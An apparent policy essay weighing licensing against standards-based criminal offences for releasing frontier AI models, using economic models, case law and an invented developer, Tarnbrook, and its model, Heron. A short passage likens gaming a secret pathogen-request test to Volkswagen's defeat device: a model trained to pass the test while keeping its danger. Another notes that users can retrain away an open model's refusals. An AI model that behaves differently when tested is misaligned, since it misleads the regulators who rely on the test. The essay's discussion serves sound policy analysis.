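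### A numerical standard in China

China comes closest to having both a licensing agency and a numerical test. Since 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can hold up a launch. Under a 2024 technical document on how to do the assessment, a company must prepare at least 2,000 questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

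An engineer could run that test before release. But the company writes its own questions, so it can choose easy ones. Many of the prohibited answers are political, such as those that undermine the state, and a model could score 99% and still explain how to make a pathogen. The Chinese test shows that a government can put a number into an AI standard, but that number may not measure the danger that worries people most.

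| Text | What a court could check fairly easily | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **NIST framework** | Very little | How much risk is acceptable |
| **EU code of practice** | Whether reports arrived on time | The risk limits, which each developer sets |
| **EU harmonised standards** | Probably whether the company used the right procedures | Often, how good the result must be |
| **SB 53** | Whether the company published a framework and reported incidents on time | Most of the framework's content |
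| **White House accord** | Whether the company hired an auditor | The content of the standards |
| **Chinese assessment** | Whether enough sampled answers passed | How hard the questions are |

A legislature could create offences based on the second column today, such as releasing a frontier model without publishing a framework, or hiding a serious incident. These would be standards-based offences about a developer's conduct, like the drug manufacturing rules. For an offence of releasing an unsafe model, somebody would first have to fill in the third column.

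### When the text changes

Suppose Congress made it a crime for a developer to release a model in breach of its own published framework. On 1 January, the developer Tarnbrook's framework sets a limit of 10 usable answers. In February, its model Heron scores 14. Tarnbrook raises the limit to 20 and publishes its reasons, as SB 53 requires for a significant change. It releases Heron on 2 March.

Tarnbrook is guilty if the offence refers statically to the January version, but innocent if the reference is dynamic, because it changed the rule before acting in a way that would have broken it. The usual worry about dynamic references is that an outside body could create a new crime, but here the accused could abolish one. This could arise in practice, since OpenAI's 2025 framework says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

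A dynamic reference to NIST's framework would give that power to the president's administration instead. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework. A criminal offence that followed each new edition could change after an election without a vote in Congress. A static reference to the 2023 text would have kept that text in force.

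Static references also have a drawback, which is most serious for tests that depend on secrecy. Suppose somebody leaks the 1,000 pathogen requests and developers train their models to pass. A US agency that had incorporated the test by regulation would normally have to propose a new version, take public comments and publish a final rule. That could easily take a year, and in the meantime a dangerous model could pass the old test and be deployed legally.

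For EU harmonised standards, the Commission lists a particular dated edition in the *Official Journal*, and a revised edition gets the same legal effect only once the Commission lists it too. As with Britain's approved codes, experts can write the update, but a public authority decides when it takes legal effect. For a test with secret questions, the authority could publish the pass mark and the procedure, and approve new questions in confidence whenever the old ones leaked.

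## Which design prevents more harm, and at what cost?

Licensing prevents more harm than a standards-based offence if government examiners catch dangers that developers miss or hide. But it delays every safe release, so it is worthwhile only if unsafe releases are harmful enough, and the examiners good enough at catching them, to justify the delay.

### Why not wait for the harm?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed a standard way to compare regulating a dangerous activity in advance with making people pay for the harm afterwards. He found that the choice depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the people responsible could afford to pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

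Making a company pay for damage afterwards works well for ordinary accidents. Tarnbrook knows more about Heron than any official does, and if it expects to pay for all the damage, it has good reason to use that knowledge. That reason is much weaker if the damage could exceed everything Tarnbrook owns.

Suppose that releasing Heron would earn Tarnbrook $2 billion but carry a 1% chance of an epidemic that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release would be bad for society. A penalty imposed only after an epidemic would not deter Tarnbrook unless it had at least $200 billion to lose, since 1% of $200 billion is $2 billion. A $5 billion fine that was certain to follow the release, with or without an epidemic, would deter a company with assets of just $2 billion. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) contains an example of the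 same form with smaller numbers.

Money would not bring back the people who died, either, and their families might never learn that Heron was involved. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) adds that enforcement is harder because responsibility for AI is split among those who design models, supply data, build products and deploy them. Each could blame the others.

These considerations favour intervening before anyone is hurt, but both model clauses already allow that. Shavell distinguishes between preventing an act, punishing the act, and punishing the harm that follows. A standards-based offence punishes the act of releasing an unsafe model. Licensing is closer to prevention, and one of Shavell's examples is refusing to let someone operate a nuclear power plant. But refusing a licence doesn't physically stop Tarnbrook from opening Heron to customers, so licensing also relies on the threat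 of punishment.

That threat has to be large. If Tarnbrook had only a one in four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion to outweigh a $2 billion profit. California's maximum of $1 million for each breach of SB 53 is far below that. Shavell argues that fines should be used before prison, because prison costs society more, and that prison becomes useful when offenders can't pay a large enough fine. This is one economic argument for making unsafe deployment a crime.

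### One standard for very different models

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put some of this into equations. A company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the total of the spending and the expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

A company that only has to pay afterwards minimises something smaller, because victims sue with probability *q* and the company can't pay more than its assets, *y*:

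*x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)*

A regulator avoids that problem by ordering a level of care directly. But in Shavell's model the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one level for every company, based on the average harm.

In an invented example, *x* is in millions of dollars and the probability of an accident is 1/(1 + *x*). An accident with Heron would cause $10 billion of harm, and one with a milder model called Wren would cause $400 million. Victims sue half the time, and each developer has $5 billion.

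| | Spending on Heron | Spending on Wren |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for society** | $99 million | $19 million |
| **Payment after harm only** | $49 million | About $13 million |
| **One standard for both** | About $71 million | About $71 million |

With payment afterwards, Heron has a 2% chance of an accident instead of the ideal 1%. The single standard brings Heron closer to the ideal but makes Wren's developer spend almost four times too much.

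A licensing agency could in principle do better than either by examining both models and requiring $99 million of care for one and $19 million for the other. But examining each model delays deployment and requires spending on examiners' salaries. The delay and spending are wasted if the examiners learn nothing that a general standard would not already account for.

(Shavell's own conclusion was that regulation and liability usually work best together. The prospect of paying for harm pushes the riskiest companies to do more than the standard requires, so the standard itself can be lower. That advantage disappears if companies are very likely to escape payment.)

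### When to decide what the law requires

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, another Harvard economist, asked when a law should get its detailed content. He calls a law a "rule" if its content is fixed in advance and a "standard" if a court decides its content afterwards. The Pathogen Standard is therefore a rule in Kaplow's sense, despite its name, and an open safety duty is a standard.

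Rules usually cost more to write than open duties but less to interpret and apply in court. People are also more likely to comply if they can find out cheaply what the law requires. If developers spend $2 million per release on lawyers and experts to work out what an open duty requires, but only $500,000 to check a release against a published test, the test saves $150 million a year across 100 releases. It would be worth spending up to that amount each year to write the test and keep it current. For something that happened once a decade, letting a court work out the answer would be cheaper.

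Under a licence, the Regulator decides what safety requires of Heron after Tarnbrook has built it but before anybody uses it. Tarnbrook gets a definite answer before it risks prosecution, though it may have spent a lot of money on training by then.

Rules set in advance can still distinguish between cases. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats a law's precision as separate from when its content is decided. The Pathogen Standard could set limits in advance of 10 usable answers for a public release and 50 for a release to vetted laboratories.

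### When is prior approval worth it?

Anthony Ogus, a law professor at the University of Manchester, compared the two designs in *Regulatory Institutions and Structures* (2001), calling them prior approval and mandatory standards. Prior approval is more restrictive, and Ogus thought its benefits had to be very large to justify the cost of examining every application, the delay, and the risk that established firms would use the system to keep out rivals.

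One argument, which draws on Shavell, is that licences might be preferable to standards in two situations. The first is when failure could be catastrophic, as with a nuclear accident. The second is when quality has too many aspects to set down in an enforceable standard, so it is easier to judge each case separately.

Frontier models arguably fit both descriptions. The history of drug regulation shows why the second matters. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing a licensing system for frontier AI, the company had checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The disaster led to the 1938 Act that first required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

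A published standard requiring a toxicity test would also have prevented those deaths if the company had obeyed it, so the case doesn't really show that licensing was necessary. Thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects abroad around 1960, is a better example. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because she was not satisfied with the evidence of its safety. No test published at the time would have detected that kind of birth defect and stopped the drug. An examiner with the power to refuse can act on a suspicion before anyone has written a standard to address it.

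The same power lets an examiner block a good product on a mistaken suspicion. Ogus also favoured letting firms choose how to meet a target, because standards that dictate methods quickly go out of date and discourage better methods. This is a reason to limit Heron's test score rather than require particular training techniques.

### A worked example

Suppose developers want to release 100 covered models a year, of which 5 are unsafe. If licensing stops 4 of the unsafe models and a standards-based offence deters 3, licensing prevents one more unsafe release but delays the 95 safe ones. These figures are invented because nobody has run either system for frontier models long enough to produce real ones.

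Let *H* be the average harm from an unsafe release and *D* the cost of delaying a safe one. Licensing is better only if

*H > 95D*

If each delay costs $10 million, an unsafe release has to do more than $950 million of harm on average.

Most unsafe releases might do no harm, so the average harm, *H*, depends heavily on rare disasters. If an unsafe release has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion epidemic, *H* is $5 billion and licensing is clearly the better design, but if the chance is 0.1%, *H* is $500 million and licensing is the worse one. Nobody can currently estimate such a small probability well enough to tell these cases apart, and people who disagree about licensing may simply be guessing differently.

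Ten million dollars also buys very little delay for a popular model. If a model brings society $2 billion of benefits a year, each day is worth about $5.5 million. A wait of 13 days, like the one between the limited and public releases of GPT-5.6, would then cost about $71 million, and *H* would have to exceed roughly $6.8 billion. (This is probably too pessimistic, because customers can keep using the previous model while they wait.)

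Delay is not the only cost. Suppose the Regulator wrongly refuses 2 of the 95 safe models, each worth $500 million, and costs $200 million a year more to run than enforcing the standards would. The yearly bill for licensing is then:

- $930 million for delaying the other 93 safe models
- $1 billion for the 2 wrongful refusals
- $200 million for administration

The total is $2.13 billion, so that is how much harm the one additional unsafe release would have to do.

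A standards-based offence can also keep safe models off the market, either because a badly designed test fails them or because their developers fear conviction. If society lost one safe model worth $500 million, the figure would fall to $1.63 billion. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that when courts make mistakes, the risk of being sued over accidents discourages useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can encourage it by making the law more predictable. By the same logic, a precise standard should deter fewer safe releases than an open duty would.

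The results are most sensitive to the gap between the two success rates.

| Unsafe releases stopped by licensing | Unsafe releases deterred by the standards offence | *H* needed, counting delay only | *H* needed, counting refusals and administration too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $317 million | $710 million |
| 4 | 2 | $475 million | $1.07 billion |
| 4 | 3 | $950 million | $2.13 billion |
| 4 | 3.5 on average | $1.9 billion | $4.26 billion |
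| 4 | 4 | Licensing is never better | Licensing is never better |

A success rate of 4 in 5 is hard to achieve. If 90% of developers with unsafe models apply for a licence, and examiners detect 90% of the dangers, licensing stops about 4 of the 5. If examiners detect only 60%, it stops 2.7, which is fewer than the standards-based offence deters, and it still delays everyone. A licensing agency without enough skilled staff could be worse than having none.

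Licensing compares better if it covers only the riskiest models. Suppose a good threshold picks out 20 of the 100 releases, including 4 of the 5 unsafe ones, and the success rates stay at 80% for licensing and 60% for the standards-based offence. Licensing then stops 3.2 of those unsafe releases on average, the standards-based offence deters 2.4, and only 16 safe models have to wait. If delay is the only cost counted, licensing comes out ahead when *H* exceeds $200 million, about a fifth of the original figure.

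Finding such a threshold is the hard part. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that small models keep catching up with larger ones, so a threshold based on computing power may miss models that matter. *Certified Safe* lists the same problem among the main obstacles to its proposal.

### The case for approving AI like aircraft

*Certified Safe* bases its licensing system mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to demonstrate each one. After successful tests, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy the model and what it had to keep monitoring.

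Under this plan, Tarnbrook would know what Heron had to achieve before finishing it, so much of the examination would happen during training, which could shorten the delay considerably. Control before training also protects against theft, since a stolen model is dangerous even if its developer never meant to release it.

The report supports its choice with the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite over ten million flights a year. But approval is only one reason for this record, alongside pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation. The figure also leaves out crashes abroad, including two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, which shows that officials can approve a product while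 knowing little more about it than its maker wants them to.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that developers might use unapproved models internally, and that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for showing that a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments for testing each requirement. The lack of a complete list and reliable experiments would also affect anyone trying to write a published standard.

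Licensing also faces a legal risk in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that requiring approval could prevent the deployment of dangerous models, but that legislators would have to design the system carefully to survive challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably threatens licensing more than standards, because American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks or publishes. It is unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If a court suspended the licensing system for two years, the licence-based clause would not prevent any harm during that time.

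### The case against rushing into it

Guha and colleagues, mostly from Stanford University, are more sceptical. They examined licensing, registration, disclosure and auditing, and asked whether each would reduce the harm it was aimed at and whether anyone could carry it out.

Critics' main technical objection to licensing is that a general-purpose model has no particular task to test. Car crash tests imitate common accidents, but a regulator can't imitate every use of such a model. Critics also worry about frequent updates, scarce government expertise and developers moving abroad.

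The objection about tasks conflicts with Ogus's argument that licensing suits products whose quality is hard to define, because Guha and colleagues think that a licensing agency can't work without a definition. Both views can be right. An examiner can refuse Heron for a reason that nobody wrote down in advance, but if she has no criteria at all, developers can't prepare or easily appeal. The argument for case-by-case judgement is therefore strongest if examiners begin with published tests and also look for other dangers.

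Each of the alternatives has its own problems.

| Approach | What it could achieve | Main weaknesses, according to Guha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Informs the public or officials about a model | Some of the information may be impossible to collect, and agencies need experts to check it |
| **Registration** | Tells officials which models exist | The criteria may not match the risk, and the burden could discourage independent research |
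| **Licensing** | Can block a dangerous release | Hard to define criteria; risks to competition; especially vulnerable to capture |
| **Auditing** | Checks developers' claims | Needs agreed criteria and independent auditors; effective but expensive |

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of the same work, notes that many of the concerns about licensing also apply to the other proposals. So not all of those concerns are reasons to prefer a standards-based offence.

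New York City ordered bias audits of AI used in hiring, to begin in January 2023, before anyone had settled how to do them. It then delayed enforcement twice because so many people asked what the audits had to contain, and published its final rule in April. A criminal offence based on such a vague test would have been much worse. Guha and colleagues also cite research on Belgian financial audits, in which more rule-based requirements reduced errors and made auditors more independent. This is modest evidence for precise published standards, though financial accounts are far easier to check than AI models.

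Registration might be the best first step if the government doesn't know enough to do more. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law has to create both good rules and the means of producing and applying them, and gives registration of frontier models as an example. Registration wouldn't directly stop any of the 5 unsafe releases, but it could help officials count releases and choose a better threshold.

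Guha and colleagues also question how much harm AI adds. They found that Wikipedia had information on dangerous pathogens similar to the pointers a chatbot gave in a well-known 2023 study. Their general point is sound, so *H* in the worked example should include only harm that would not have happened without the model. But the comparison is out of date, because today's models are far more capable and can help plan and troubleshoot work, which an encyclopedia can't.

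### Do cars settle the argument?

Car safety regulation seems to offer a natural experiment, because the American system is close to the standards-based design and the European Union's is close to licensing. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Officials later buy and test some of the cars, and can order a recall. In the European Union, a national authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it.

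Road deaths are weak evidence about the effect of approval. Americans die on the roads at more than twice the EU rate per head, but they also drive further, in larger vehicles, on different kinds of roads and under different rules on speed, alcohol and seat belts. The safety standards differ too, so a European car might be safer because of what the standard requires rather than who checks it. To isolate the effect of approval, a study would have to compare similar cars under similar standards, count the dangerous defects that reached customers, and allow for how hard officials had looked for them.

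The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that a company can cheat the tests required for approval. The United States requires a government certificate before a car is sold for pollution, though not for safety. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million cars worldwide with software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions only during it. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved the cars. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States.

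An approval system can fail completely if a product behaves differently when officials test it. Tarnbrook could train Heron to pass the 1,000 requests while leaving the underlying danger in place. A standards-based offence would have the same weakness because it would rely on the same test. In either system, the Regulator would need to test models again after release, in ways that developers can't predict.

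Tests can also leave out important risks. Guha and colleagues mention that crash tests have long relied on dummies modelled on men, which may partly explain why women fare worse in real crashes. An examiner who used only the standard dummy would miss the greater risk to women, just as the manufacturer did.

### Who can afford to comply?

A fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small company. If preparing an application costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 40% for one with $50 million. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes this argument against requiring approval before release. It suggests that this difference may explain why an established company like OpenAI once favoured licensing, as critics already suspected in 2023.

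Guha and colleagues support the concern with evidence from medicine. One study they cite estimated the median cost of developing a new drug at $1.141 billion, and another found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. But a careful company would do much of the drug research anyway, so the approval requirement accounts for only part of that cost.

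The evidence on occupational licensing is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that it reduced employment in the licensed jobs, while some studies of health care found that it improved quality. This evidence probably applies poorly to AI, because a plumber's licence restricts who may work rather than checking each piece of work.

A standards-based offence has fixed costs too. If the Pathogen Standard requires $15 million of laboratory work, the small developer has to pay for that work whether or not it also needs a licence. Licensing adds the remaining $5 million and the wait for a review. The wait may matter more, since a start-up with six months of cash would run out of money during a nine-month review.

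### Openly published models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make the choice harder, because they increase both *H* and the costs of licensing.

Releasing an AI model's files can cause greater harm because nobody can recall them, so checking the model beforehand matters more. In 1937, by contrast, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the poisonous medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide and recovered 234 gallons.

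However, many people who publish or modify open models can't afford to apply for a licence, and some don't have a company. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could make it harder for outsiders to discover problems, since much of what researchers know about large models comes from studying open ones. Losing that research would make the remaining models less safe in ways the worked example doesn't include.

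A published standard is easier on small projects than a licence if the test is cheap, but it could be just as restrictive in practice. Users can often remove an open model's refusals with a little retraining, so a sensible test would measure what the model can do once they are removed. A powerful open model might fail that test even if its developer acted responsibly. Neither offence would do much about a developer that publishes a dangerous model from a country with no such law.

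### Capture under both designs

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Guha and colleagues consider licensing particularly vulnerable to capture. They cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations.

Licensing lets officials favour particular companies. They could approve one company in two weeks and ask its rival for another round of tests, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the extra tests were justified. Favouritism is harder to hide in a published standard, because the same text applies to everyone. Ogus makes the related point that uniform standards are less open to manipulation than standards that vary between firms.

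But a committee has to write the standard, and large developers have the most experts to send to it. If Tarnbrook's engineers persuaded the committee to raise the limit from 10 usable answers to 20, an unsafe Heron would become legal. They could also make the standard stricter in ways that hurt only their rivals, for example by requiring tests in a type of laboratory that Tarnbrook owns and start-ups would have to rent. Both changes could look like ordinary technical advice.

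A captured standard may also do more damage than a captured licensing decision. If an official wrongly approves Heron, one unsafe model reaches the public, but if the limit is too lax, every developer can release models that are just as dangerous without committing a crime.

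## Can the two designs be combined?

Yes, many regulatory laws already combine them. The laws on water pollution permits, financial authorisation, drug trials and Britain's annual car tests all combine permission with published rules. These laws differ in what they make criminal, and each still has some weakness of a purely licence-based or purely standards-based offence.

### A licence with standards as its conditions

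The Clean Water Act, America's main law on water pollution, makes it unlawful to discharge a pollutant except in compliance with the Act (33 U.S.C. § 1311). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or an approved state agency can give a factory a permit, on condition that its discharges meet the Act's standards (§ 1342). The permit turns general standards into limits for that factory, such as a maximum amount of a chemical per day.

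Discharging without a permit and breaching a permit carry the same penalties. The EPA lists them as alternatives in its summary of the crime, and section 1319 of the US Code sets the punishment for both according to what the offender knew.

| Mental state | Maximum prison term, first offence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | None (civil penalty only) | Up to $25,000 a day |
| **Negligence** | 1 year | $2,500 to $25,000 a day |
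| **Knowledge** | 3 years | $5,000 to $50,000 a day |
| **Knowledge of the breach and of imminent danger to someone's life or safety** | 15 years | Up to $250,000, or $1 million for an organisation |

Under section 1342(k) of the Clean Water Act, a factory that keeps to its permit counts as complying with most of the Act, even if the EPA set the limits too generously. Lawyers call this protection the permit shield. It does not cover standards for toxic pollutants that harm human health.

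A licence for Heron could likewise include the limit of 10 usable answers as a condition. Tarnbrook would then commit a crime if it released Heron without a licence or if a licensed Heron went over the limit. This closes the gap in the bare licence-based clause, under which a licensed but unsafe release is not a crime. The Regulator could also set a stricter limit for Heron than for a milder model such as Wren.

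Tarnbrook would still have to wait for a licence, and the Regulator could still overlook something. If Heron's licence didn't mention hacking, the shield would protect Tarnbrook even if Heron hacked into hospitals. A partial remedy, based on the exception for toxic pollutants, would be to keep a short list of extreme dangers outside the shield.

The Act also dealt with two problems that an AI regulator would face at the start. The EPA could issue permits before the standards were ready, on whatever conditions it thought necessary. Until the end of 1974, a factory that had applied for a permit could generally keep discharging while it waited, unless it had caused the delay by withholding information. A similar rule would suit AI models already on sale when a licensing law began, but it would be reckless to apply it to new ones.

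### Conditions that prescribe a result

A licence condition can limit what the licence holder does or make the holder responsible for outcomes. The US Supreme Court considered the second kind in *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats sewage and rainwater together and can overflow into the Pacific in heavy rain. In 2019 the EPA added two conditions to the plant's permit. One prohibited any discharge that contributed to a breach of the water quality standards for the surrounding ocean, and the other prohibited any that created "pollution, contamination, or nuisance" under California law.

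The city could have followed every specific instruction in its permit and still broken the law because the sea was too dirty. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Act does not authorise such conditions. Justice Alito wrote that the EPA must work out what a plant should do and tell it. Otherwise the permit shield would give little protection, because a careful company could never be sure it had complied. He also noted that the Act has no method for dividing blame when dozens of plants discharge into the same water. According to Morgan Lewis' *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority* (2025), the ruling made existing permit limits of this kind unenforceable.

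Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the conditions were plainly "limitations", the word used in the statute. An airline, for example, limits the weight of a suitcase without telling passengers what to pack. She said a court could strike down an individual condition if it was unreasonable.

Heron's limit of 10 usable answers is more like the airline's limit than San Francisco's conditions, because Tarnbrook can run the test before release, just as a passenger can weigh a suitcase at home. A condition that Heron "must not contribute to a serious cyberattack" would be much closer to the conditions the Court rejected. Tarnbrook could not check in advance whether it would comply, and an attacker might use Heron to write code and a rival's model to choose the target.

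The ruling interprets one statute, so Congress could expressly allow such conditions in an AI law. Barrett seems right to me about the ordinary meaning of "limitation", but Alito's concern about notice is a good reason not to imprison people for an outcome that nobody can measure beforehand.

Specific conditions take a lot of work to write. An opinion article, Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits*, warned that regulators cannot draft detailed enough conditions for every permit, and that permits may protect the water less as a result. Alito's answer to this concern was that the EPA has the expertise, and can refuse a permit until the applicant supplies the information the agency needs. An AI regulator could also refuse, but it would have much less experience than the EPA, which has regulated sewage for half a century.

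### A crime for companies outside the system

British financial law reserves most of its criminal penalties for people who never got permission. Section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), known as the general prohibition, bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom without being authorised or exempt (Veale, 2017, *FCA Investigations*). These activities include banking, insurance and investment business. Breaking the prohibition is a crime under section 23, with a maximum of two years in prison, but the accused has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

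An authorised firm does not commit an offence merely by breaking a rule made by either of the two financial regulators. The regulator can instead publicly censure the firm, fine it or suspend its permission.

If AI law worked like this, Tarnbrook would face prosecution for releasing Heron without authorisation. If it were authorised and released a version that scored 14, it would face only a fine. Engineers would not risk prison over an unlucky test run. The Regulator could also write looser rules, such as a duty to take "suitable" measures, with less danger of unfairness. Because authorisation covers the firm rather than each product, Tarnbrook would not have to wait for authorisation before every release.

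The weakness is that no official examines Heron before release, and an authorised company that knowingly releases a dangerous model might face only a fine. Frankfurter's worry that companies would treat fines as a licence fee would apply again.

Parliament's exception for consumer credit could help combine the two designs. An authorised firm that carries on certain lending or debt collection business outside its permission commits a crime, but prosecutors cannot charge it if the regulator has already sanctioned it for the same breach. A legislature could treat AI the same way, leaving most breaches to the Regulator and making a few criminal, such as knowingly releasing a model that fails the Pathogen Standard. The ban on a second punishment is fair to the firm, but a weak regulator could protect a serious offender from prosecution by quickly imposing a small fine.

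### Notice followed by a waiting period

A drug company in the United States can begin testing a new drug on people without formal approval, but it must first send the FDA an application describing the drug and the planned trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" or lets the trial start sooner. An experimental drug is still an unapproved drug, so a company that ships one without following this process can commit the ordinary drug misdemeanour.

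An AI law could make it a crime to release a covered model without giving notice, before the 30 days are up, or during a hold. Like a missing licence, each of these offences would be easy to prove from the Regulator's records. The main difference from licensing is that if the Regulator does nothing, Tarnbrook can release Heron on day 30 instead of having to keep waiting.

This protects developers from regulatory delay, but it leaves the public unprotected when the regulator has too few staff to examine every model. If four examiners receive 200 notices a year and each takes two weeks to examine a model, they can examine about 104, and the other 96 go on sale unexamined. Under a licence requirement, those 96 would have to wait, including the harmless ones.

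The FDA acknowledged the time pressure in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, explaining that its rules on holds have to suit a process that gives reviewers "little time". One commenter wanted most holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, except where the safety or rights of the people in the trial were at stake. That exception would cover almost every hold on an AI model, since safety would usually be the reason. An immediate hold with a fast appeal would make more sense.

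A 30-day wait would cost society about $165 million for a popular model, at $5.5 million a day. Tarnbrook could reduce this cost by giving notice while it was still preparing the launch. The White House's voluntary review has a similar 30-day period but lacks the FDA's power to impose a hold.

### Certification by an outside body

Most cars in Britain need an annual certificate, known as an MOT, once they are three years old. Private garages approved by the government test the brakes, lights and other parts against a published manual. Driving without a valid MOT is an offence whatever the car's condition, and driving a dangerous car is a separate offence even if the car recently passed its MOT.

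The MOT therefore combines a permission offence with published standards, and the government doesn't have to employ thousands of mechanics. An AI version would require Tarnbrook to have an approved laboratory certify that Heron meets the Pathogen Standard. More laboratories could open as demand grew, which would ease the shortage of government examiners. The FRONTIER Act relies on similar outside verifiers, and the MONITOR Act combines them with what Hashim and colleagues call a "full-on licensing regime".

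Garages and laboratories have an incentive to be lenient because they want repeat business. If one laboratory scores Heron at 14 and another scores it at 9, Tarnbrook will probably use the second one next time. Economists including Esther Duflo studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

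Measuring smoke is easier than deciding whether an answer about pathogens is usable, but the incentive is the same. An AI law should therefore let the Regulator choose the laboratory and repeat some of its tests. Both would still depend on the standard, and neither would catch a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

Certifiers can also attach conditions to their approval. Under section 1341 of the US Code, a state must certify that certain federally licensed projects will meet water quality rules, and the limits in its certificate become conditions of the federal licence. A laboratory might similarly certify Heron only for use by vetted researchers. But because breaking that condition could be a crime, a private laboratory should probably just recommend it and let the Regulator decide.

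### A crime of defying an order to stop

A legislature could let developers release what they like and make it a crime only to ignore an order to stop, like the emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act. British workplace law already has an offence of this kind. An inspector who thinks an activity risks serious injury can serve a prohibition notice without showing that the company has broken any rule, and the notice may take effect at once. Ignoring it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The company can appeal to a tribunal but normally has to obey in the meantime.

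Other laws enforce stop orders with daily financial penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order and up to $2 million a day for having no kill switch, according to Roll Call. If Heron earned Tarnbrook $5.5 million a day, a $20 million penalty would be more than three times what the company gained by defying the order. The Clean Water Act sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 a day for defying an EPA order, the same as for breaching a permit.

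This combination burdens safe developers the least and gives the accused the clearest notice. But Tarnbrook could release a model it knew to be dangerous and commit no crime until an order arrived. If it published Heron's files, an order the next morning would come too late. Stop orders therefore work best when added to checks before release, particularly for dangers the checks missed.

### One combined clause

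The following clause joins most of these pieces. Like the two bare clauses, it is invented and simplified.

1. A person who deploys a covered model commits an offence if the model has no clearance, fails a standard listed in the Schedule, or is under a stop order.
2. A covered model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, including fine-tuning, and that reaches a danger level listed in the Schedule when its safeguards are off.
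3. A model gains clearance 30 days after the Regulator receives a report from an approved laboratory that the model meets every standard, unless the Regulator objects in that time. Clearance lasts one year and covers updates within a change plan filed with the report. During that year, the model has to meet the standards as they stood on the day it gained clearance.
4. While a model has clearance, failing a standard is not an offence if the developer tells the Regulator about any evidence of the failure within 72 hours of finding it.
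5. The Regulator may withdraw clearance, on 14 days' notice, from a model that fails a standard. It may also order anyone to stop deploying a covered model that presents an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A court must hear an appeal against a stop order within 14 days, and the order stays in force until then.
6. It is a defence to prove that the accused took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Anyone other than the developer also has a defence if they believed on reasonable grounds that the model had clearance. Neither defence is available to a person who knew of a stop order.
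7. The maximum penalty is a fine of 5% of worldwide revenue for a company, or $100,000 for an individual. An individual who knew that the model had no clearance, failed a standard or was under a stop order may also receive up to five years in prison.

The second paragraph contains the capability threshold. In the invented Schedule, a model reaches the only danger level if it gives usable help on more than 100 of the 1,000 pathogen requests with its safeguards off. The limit of 10 applies to the model as customers receive it. So the danger level determines whether Heron needs clearance, and the Pathogen Standard determines whether its safeguards are good enough.

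Small developers do not have to run the danger test because of the 10^25-operation threshold. The FRONTIER Act instead varies its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Using developer size would be easier, but either method could miss a dangerous model.

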